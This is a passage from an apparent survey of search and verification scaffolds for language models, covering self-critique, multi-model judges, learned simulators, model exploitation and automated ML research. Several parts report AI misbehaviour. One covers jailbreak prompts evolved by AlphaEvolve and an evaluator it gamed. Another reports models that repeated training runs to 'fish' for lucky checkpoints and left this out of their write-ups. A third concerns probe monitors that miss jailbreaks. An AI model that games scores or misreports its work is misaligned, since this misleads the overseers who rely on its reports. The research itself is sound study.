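Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded from such results that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. People who expect self-criticism to work rely largely on an idea from complexity theory, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that this idea is irrelevant if a model works by retrieving something similar to its training data, since it may have seen no more good criticisms than good plans. The low scores on Mystery Blocksworld support their argument, because changing the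 names in a problem makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

In the proposed LLM-Modulo framework, a language model generates candidate plans and external critics check each one. "Hard" critics test correctness, such as whether every action is possible or a trip stays within its budget. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, assess qualities such as style. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt, and the loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. People help build the critics for each kind of task but don't guide the model during the search.

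Any plan the loop returns satisfies the critics' rules, but the loop returns nothing if the model never generates such a plan. With an exact checker and up to 15 rounds, this approach solved 82% of Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, for which the model had difficulty producing plausible plans. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods solved 0.7% of problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding the critics raised that rate about sixfold, but the great majority of problems remained unsolved.

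### Better checking by the same model

Google DeepMind researchers later got a very different result on Blocksworld. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used much the same loop with models from 2024. Self-judging, with a majority vote over five judgements of each plan, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%. With an exact checker in the same loop, accuracy reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% with a single self-judgement per plan.

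Much of the improvement came from the instructions to the judge. They listed the rules for each action and told the model to go through the plan one move at a time, check that the move was allowed, and write down the resulting arrangement of blocks. On a version with up to seven blocks, ten rounds with these instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered the final accuracy to 74.4%, and removing the step-by-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt merely asked the model to reason about whether the plan was correct, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than a single attempt.

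Following a plan move by move is easier than inventing one, and the detailed prompt made the model follow the plan this way. A vague prompt probably left it to judge whether the plan looked right. Bohnet and colleagues did not test the Game of 24 or graph colouring, so their results don't show whether better instructions would have made self-judging work there.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) applied far more computing to mathematics and logic problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked the most promising ones 50 times each. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. When the top answers had nearly equal scores, it compared them in pairs, because a disagreement between two solutions shows where an error may be.

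| Benchmark (questions) | One attempt | Majority vote over 200 | Self-judging over 200 | o1-preview, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second paper (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

With self-judging, the ordinary Gemini model beat the published scores of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, on all four benchmarks. The leads are small except on MATH, and each Gemini score comes from one run. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, well ahead of Gemini's 69%, but only 26% on AIME. The safest comparison is with Gemini's own single attempts, which self-judging improved on by a large margin. It cost up to about $650 per AIME question.

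On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 answers were "1", and only one was the correct answer, 601. A majority vote would have chosen "1". When the model judged its own answers, it gave 601 a score of 98%, "1" a score of 36%, and the best-rated wrong answer 76%.

More samples also made the judging more accurate. On questions with at least one right answer among the samples, Gemini chose correctly more often when it had more to choose from, even though the number of wrong answers also grew. Zhao and colleagues think a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clear and rigorous argument, which is easier to verify.

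### Training a model to grade proofs

Developers can also train a model to be a better judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. Their proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws.

Mathematicians first scored a set of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The team then trained a grader with a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the grader's score and $s$ the mathematician's. With this reward alone, a grader could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing flaws that weren't there. So the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real, and included its verdict in the first grader's reward. The second grader's average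 rating of the quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof writer was then trained to assess its own work. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the quality of the proof and the rest on how accurately it assessed that proof, so it received a higher reward for reporting an error than for leaving it out.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its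 proof.

This is strong evidence that a model can judge its own difficult work. However, the model learned this skill before the search started, through training that began with human grades.

### Measurements on newer models

Language models still often misjudge proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), their balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of incorrect proofs it rejects. Even 87.7% is low for a search on hard problems. If a judge is right that often on both kinds of proof, and one proof in ten is correct, only 44% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. The wording of the prompt still matters. One prompt made the models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%.

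Agents often check their work badly even when they could run a test. *CLI-Universe* (2026) sorts the failures of four leading models on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The largest group for every model, 47% to 60% of its failures, involved stopping too early or checking the work poorly or not at all. GPT-5.3-Codex tended to skip the check, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often made a weak one. (Another model assigned the causes, so the percentages are approximate.)

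Some models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work as they write, so their unaided competence includes part of what a scaffold once added. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found almost no gain from self-judging in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained in long reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

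The claim that language models cannot verify their own work is therefore out of date. But the tests on GPT-4 still show that a loop with a poor judge can do worse than a single attempt, and a current model can be a poor judge if the task is unfamiliar or the prompt is vague.

### Errors that author and judge share

Self-judging can recover a right answer that the model would not have put first, but only if the model produces that answer in the first place. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME test, 11 of the 15 questions had a right answer among the 200 samples, so no judge could have scored above 11. Gemini scored 8.

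A tighter limit comes from mistakes that the model makes both as author and as judge, because repeated checks filter out only its random errors. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right and that it always accepts those. A tenth of its wrong answers rest on a false belief, and it always accepts those too. It accepts each of the other wrong answers with a 20% chance per check. After one check, 28% of accepted answers are right. Requiring answers to pass three checks raises this to 51%, but no number of checks can raise it above 53%. If the model instead had a 20% chance per check of accepting any wrong answer, three checks would raise it to 93%.

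In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured shared errors in six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

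Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the same error 79% of the time. In a five-round loop, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers on each dataset were accepted while still wrong, and fewer than 6% were corrected. The model did better with a narrower check, in which it identified a visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, then looked for that detail without knowing which answer it had given. As in Blocksworld, the model judged answers better when judging was a different and easier task than producing them.

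Models also miss some errors they can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error when the prompt presented it as someone else's, but missed the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3%, so the models usually had the necessary knowledge. A scaffold can fix this kind of failure, but not a false belief, with a better prompt.

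A different model may not hold the same false belief. Lu and colleagues found that gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answer, and shrank as the two models became more alike. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, so the three together could catch many errors that one alone would miss.

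Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built such a combination from many judges, none with more than 72 billion parameters. Their method, Weaver, estimates how reliable each judge is from how often the judges agree, and gives the more reliable ones more weight. It needs the correct answers to only about 1% of the questions. When Weaver chose among its samples, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model with extensive training in reasoning. Weaver assumes that the judges err independently, so it can still choose a wrong answer when most of them make the same error.

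(Their "generation-verification gap" is the share of questions for which the model produces a right answer but the judges fail to select it. In that sense a large gap is bad, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it is what makes self-judging useful.)

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that even an unrelated judge misses more of a strong model's errors, because they are subtler. It also warns that if accepted answers become training data, the model learns the errors its judge misses. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare correct answers.

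## Simulators as evaluators of plans for the real world

A model that judges a plan by reading it can miss what would go wrong in practice. Carrying out the plan would reveal the problem, but most actions can't be undone and retried a thousand times. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, note that a single shopping site offers many irreversible actions, such as submitting an order or creating an account.

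A simulator, a program that predicts the outcome of an action, can replace trying the action in the real world. The scaffold prompts the language model for several possible actions, runs each through the simulator, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the action with the best score. It then observes the result and plans again from there, so the system behaves much like an agent. Engineers call this procedure *model predictive control*.

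### An exact simulator

The rules of the board game Go determine the position after every move, so a program can simulate a game without error. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used such simulation in 2017. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network can play without search if a program always picks its most probable move.

With search, the program explores possible continuations before it moves. From each position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

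$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with the moves that the network rates as likely and turns to others if those lead to poor positions. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

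Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured their program's strength with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network alone rated 3,055, and with five seconds of search per move it rated 5,185. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same network with search. An earlier version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 rated 4,858.

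The competence bound fails here, because the network's weights don't change during play. The network still proposes the moves and evaluates unfinished positions. The simulator supplies only the consequences of each move, but these let the search correct a bad first guess.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Nobody can write down the rules of a website or a kitchen as exactly as those of Go. A *world model* instead learns from data to predict the results of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, searched within it, and still played the three board games at a superhuman level.

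Dreamer 4 applies the idea to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large three-dimensional world. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They added a part that chooses actions and a part that predicts rewards, then improved the choices by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generated, so the agent never played the real game during training.

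In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model that learned to imitate the same recordings, did so 11% of the time. Part of this lead came from what Dreamer 4's network had learned by predicting video, which helped it imitate the recordings. Practice in the simulator added more, especially on the harder items. Dreamer 4 also found diamonds in 0.7% of games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found them too, but by playing 100 million steps of the real game.

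Hafner and colleagues tested the simulator's accuracy by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the simulator's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 can attempt a task this long because it learns to estimate rewards beyond the simulated stretch, and because people gave it a sequence of intermediate tasks to follow.

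### Predicting the result of a click

Gu and colleagues' WebDreamer uses a language model as the simulator. GPT-4o proposes several actions on a web page and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change. It then scores each prediction 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if the action would be wrong, and the scaffold averages several such scores. WebDreamer takes the highest-scoring action and repeats the process on the real page that results.

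The table compares its success rates with those of an agent that acts without simulating and those of a tree search that tries actions on the real pages.

| Benchmark (tasks) | No simulation | WebDreamer | Tree search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (104) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

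Tree search has to undo its steps, so it works only on VisualWebArena, whose websites are copies that the researchers can reset. It succeeded slightly more often there than WebDreamer but took four to five times as long. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the agent without simulation. Its gains over that agent are modest in absolute terms, amounting to five tasks on Mind2Web-Live.

WebDreamer is a form of self-judging because the same model proposes actions, predicts their results and judges them. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the actions without predicting their results, most of the gain disappeared. As in Blocksworld, the model judged better when it first wrote down what each action would do.

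Gu and colleagues also tested the simulator separately, on 141 web pages where they knew a correct action and some wrong ones. With GPT-4o's predictions, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one on 81% of pages. This held at every step in only 52% of tasks. Both figures overstate the simulator's accuracy because ties count as successes, so a simulator that led to the same score for every action would get 100%.

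Newer work trains language models specifically for this purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web pages, phones and command lines. If an agent taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, for example, the model generates the checkout screen. The team used these simulators mainly to train agents. An operator can instruct the simulator to create difficulties that rarely occur in real use, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. The team reports that training this way produced larger gains than training in real environments alone.

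An accurate simulator helps only if the agent uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment, in tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and robot manipulation, and let them decide when to test an action in it before acting. Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, although the GPT-5 models did not. In AlphaGo Zero, an ordinary program supplies the skill that many of these models lacked, by deciding what to simulate and how each result affects the next choice.

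### Robots in generated video

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, can plan the movements of a robot arm. Its creators trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot video. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts where each would lead and concentrates the next 800 around the best. After ten rounds the robot makes one movement, looks at the result and plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robots in two new laboratories picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. A policy that had learned by imitation managed 15% and 10%. (A *policy* is whatever chooses the actions, here a neural network.)

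V-JEPA 2 predicts a compact description of each scene instead of every pixel, so it needs only 16 seconds to plan a movement. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates full video, took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed the task.

A video simulator can also test a finished policy, which is less demanding because it involves no search. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to show what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. The policy selects movements based on the generated images, the generator produces new images based on those movements, and a person judges whether the robot succeeded in the resulting eight-second video.

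The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. It ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success rates the most. Unfamiliar objects to pick up had the largest effect, followed by a new background, then extra toys on the table. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, though it was based on only a few conditions. Contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared beside the gripper.

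The simulator also let the team look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the policy closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The team then set up the scene with real props, and the robot did the same thing.

### The fee that the simulator leaves out

A search can exploit a simulator's mistakes, just as it can exploit gaps in an incomplete test. It can settle on an action that looks good only because the simulator is wrong about it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

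Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle as cheaply as possible. Most shops list the kettle at $40 and charge $40. On average, one shop in 20 lists it at $34 but adds a $12 fee at checkout, so the buyer pays $46. The simulator predicts the checkout page from the product page, which doesn't mention the fee, so it predicts a price of $34 at these shops. The agent compares some shops picked at random and buys where the predicted price is lowest.

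| Shops compared | Chance of buying from a shop with the fee | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $40.30 |
| 10 | 40% | $42.41 |
| 50 | 92% | $45.54 |

The simulator is accurate for 95% of shops, and its average error is only 60 cents. But the agent that uses it to compare 50 shops nearly always picks one where the simulator is wrong, and would do better choosing at random. The scoring rule is correct, because a lower total really is better. Random errors in a score also mislead a search, but here the simulator's error always favours the same shops.

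The simulator's mistake would be hard to spot, since the predicted checkout page could be right in every line except one. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore judges planning with video models by *regret*, the value lost by not taking the best action. In the example, the regret is $6 whenever the agent chooses a shop with the fee over an honest one. Some changes don't appear in any observation; *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can alter a computer without producing any informative output. A simulator that learns from what appeared on the screen may never learn what changed.

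*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are practically unavoidable. It calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real performance. In any sufficiently rich set of policies, every simulator has such a pair unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem doesn't show that these errors matter in practice, because the two policies may differ by a trivial amount and a planner may never consider either.

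Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often exploitation happens. One of their tasks, Wall, requires moving through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences per round and centred the next round on the best 30, and the researchers carried out its current plan after every round. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving throughout. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in the first 30 rounds, but its plan at the end of those rounds failed on 64 of them.

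Tian and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved twice as far as the stored positions indicated, so the world model underestimated movement by half. The search then found plans whose movements were too large. The model's average error on held-out data looked normal, and none of the warning signs the researchers tried reliably distinguished failing plans from good ones.

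They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common but far from universal. A developer can test for it by carrying out the plans from successive rounds on a few dozen problems.

### Remedies and what they cost

Tian and colleagues also compared several remedies on the Wall task, each with a single plan and no chance to correct it.

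| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check the plan against its own prediction | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

Penalizing disagreement between models is a standard way to account for uncertainty. Several world models predict the result of each plan, and the planner lowers the plan's score when their predictions differ, since models tend to disagree about situations that were rare in their training data. This requires training and running several models, and it also penalizes good plans that are unfamiliar. It can't catch an error that all the models share. In the kettle example, five simulators trained on the same product pages would all predict $34, and the penalty would be zero.

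The most successful check uses a small extra network to estimate what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next, and penalises the plan if this estimate differs from the planned movement. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. But it brought no significant gain on tasks where the planner had rarely gone wrong, and in one case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

Other systems keep the search close to familiar behaviour. The V-JEPA 2 team limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few large ones. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4 for straying far from the way people play. They trained its simulator on both ordinary play and successes to avoid overly optimistic predictions. Restricting the search can rule out unusual solutions that would have worked, as can limiting what a program search may edit.

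A planner can also look less far ahead, because errors accumulate when each prediction builds on the last. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a simple rule for a task with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what follows an action, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of ranking mistake, in total reward, that the user can accept. No larger mistake can occur if the planner looks ahead fewer than about

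$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

steps. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is ten steps. Looking ahead 100 steps with the same guarantee would require a simulator with a hundredth of the error. The rule covers the worst case, so a planner can often look further without harm.

WebDreamer worked best when it predicted only one step. With two or three steps it still beat the agent without simulation, but by less, because GPT-4o began to generate clicks on things that the predicted page did not contain. But a planner that looks only a short way ahead can't detect the value of a first step that helps only later. To move a cup, a robot has to move towards it first, which may not make the scene look more like the goal. In V-JEPA 2, the robot was therefore given extra pictures of the cup in its grip and near its destination, so people did part of the planning.

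Replanning is often the most effective remedy because it brings in real observations. On the Wall task, with searches of only ten rounds, the ordinary planner solved 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% when it could replan once. In the kettle example, an agent that reads the real checkout page will see the $46 and can still go back, but replanning comes too late if the fee appears only on the next card statement.

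Replanning also takes time. At four minutes per movement, moving one object with Cosmos would take more than an hour. Replanning doesn't always make up for a poor search, either. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate with replanning was 70%, and adding Tian and colleagues' check raised it to 81%.

### How far simulated checks reach

Simulation extends automatic checking beyond code and mathematics, but a learned simulator only predicts a plan's outcome and cannot verify it the way a proof checker verifies a proof. This limitation matters more when a search optimizes more strongly against the simulator. The Veo simulator did well at ranking eight robot policies that nobody had tuned to it, which is a mild test. Choosing the best of thousands of plans is a much harder test, and a simulator can fail it even when its average error is normal.

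It is safer to narrow the options with a simulator and make the final decision with a real test. The Veo team did this when it recreated dangerous scenes with props. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does the same with research proposals. A language model predicts how each proposal would turn out, and the system then runs a few of the top-rated ones for real and adds the results to the records the model uses to make predictions. Testing the top-rated proposals is useful because their ratings are the most likely to result from a mistake.

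A loop that uses a learned simulator is limited largely by what the simulator has learned about the world. WebDreamer could improve on GPT-4o's first choice because GPT-4o could already predict a lot about how websites respond. Simulated clicks would not reveal a fee missing from both GPT-4o's training data and the page, but one visit to the real checkout would. There are probably fewer recordings of irreversible actions to learn from, and replanning cannot correct a mistake once such an action is taken. Simulators are therefore likely to be least reliable for irreversible decisions, where a substitute for trial and error would be most valuable.

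## Machine-learning research: results that can be scored, at a cost

Machine-learning research looks well suited to a search loop because a program can carry out an idea for training a better model, and a test can score the resulting model. But the evaluator has to train a model before it can score the idea, which can take hours on expensive chips. The score also varies from run to run, and a method that helps a small model on one dataset may not help with a larger model or different data.

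### What $10,000 buys

Suppose scoring one candidate requires a 20-hour training run on a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour. Each candidate then costs $50, so $10,000 pays for 200 of them. At that price, scoring the two million programs of a long FunSearch run would cost $100 million.

Luck also affects the scores. If it shifts each score by about one point, a real one-point improvement is easy to miss among 200 candidates. Running every candidate five times cuts the typical error to under half a point but leaves money for only 40 candidates. The table shows the chance that at least one of the proposals is a real improvement.

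| Share of proposals that are real improvements | 200 proposals, one run each | 40 proposals, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 4% |

A compromise is to run 100 proposals once and the best 20 of them five more times, which also takes 200 runs.

When a check costs a fraction of a cent, a weak model can make up for poor proposals by generating more of them. Here, at $100 per check, a model whose proposals succeed one time in 1,000 would need $100,000 to match the results that a model with a success rate of one in 100 gets for $10,000. The quality of proposals therefore matters more than their number, and the underlying model limits the search more as checks get more expensive.

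*Frontis-MA1* measures this effect on past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. With the same search program and 12 hours per task, training the model to propose better programs raised its average medal rate from 39% to 61%. On a second set of tasks, using a better search program with the same model raised the share of tasks where the system matched the best known result from 20% to 50%.

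### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a request is harmful. These probes check whether users are asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read each request.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* explains that probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones. The search started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all tokens, so a harmful sentence can get lost among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Training on long prompts largely fixes this but costs 22 times as much. To keep the search affordable, the team trained candidates only on short prompts and used long ones only for scoring. They also stored Gemini's internal activity on disk so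 they could test new probes without running Gemini again.

AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs in one large run. Each design's score was the worst of several weighted error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted 50 times as much as a missed attack. The evolved designs use the tokens with the most extreme values instead of averaging, an idea that the researchers had also developed by hand.

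By the team's estimate, the run closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible performance. The improvement on test data was still smaller than the search score suggested. In the final comparison, which weights the errors differently, test error fell by a little over a quarter:

| | Starting probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
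| Jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.53% |

The evolved probe did far better than the starting probe on attacks in long prompts, which the search score measured. It did worse on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety measures, which the score left out. The two probes did equally well on other classification tasks with a different model, Gemma 2 9B, so the gain seems specific to the problem that the search scored.

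Noise also inflated the search score. Copies of the same design can have different error rates when trained from different random starting points, and the team believes that a large early improvement came from lucky starts. They reduced the problem by having the evaluator train several copies of each design. The loop started from a much weaker design than the researchers' best hand-designed probes, which had test errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, but the evolved probe's test error was not significantly different from theirs.

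The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt for writing jailbreaks, which they needed to test the probes. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. After the team counted missing responses as failures, the search raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

They advise starting with a short run, comparing the results on measures that the search does not optimise, finding out why those measures lag behind, and only then paying for a longer run. They found surprising failures common and warn that building a good evaluator takes a lot of work.

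Gains carry over better to new tasks when the search is scored on varied tasks. On *Evo-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved another model's scaffold by testing it on 160 tasks of several kinds. On 448 new tasks, the scaffold's score rose from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a human-built scaffold.

### Choosing experiments

When experiments are expensive, a good researcher needs few of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill in 20 models on eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate agent codes it, runs it on a single chip and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

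Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. If the expert used the full 40 hours to reach a final score and a model matched that score in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

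The models do this by using known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so we can't tell from these tasks whether people or models are better at inventing methods.

The people behind the best human runs handled noise better. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment from a different random start.

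More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. The gain may not justify the extra cost when experiments run on one cheap chip, but the same reasoning would add very little to the cost of an experiment that uses thousands of chips.

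### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a task that did require invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new way of training a language model further after its initial training, and the new method had to beat a strong existing one. At $2.50 an hour, that chip time costs $7,500, as much as 150 runs of the kind in the worked example. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

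GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The figure was 35% before Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5's notes describe some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its own. Recording only the best score rewards this practice, so an evaluator also has to account for how many runs it took to get that score.

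Models had trouble implementing the right idea as well as finding it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success and nobody knows how many other ideas researchers tried and abandoned. The result is also compatible with Opus 5.5's lead over the experts in *TasteVal*, where a model could do well by combining known methods to improve on a deliberately weak starting point. Epoch AI's task required a new method that improved on a strong one.

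### Research questions without a score

Much machine-learning research has no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for calls to the model, along with chip time and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

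The agents did the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

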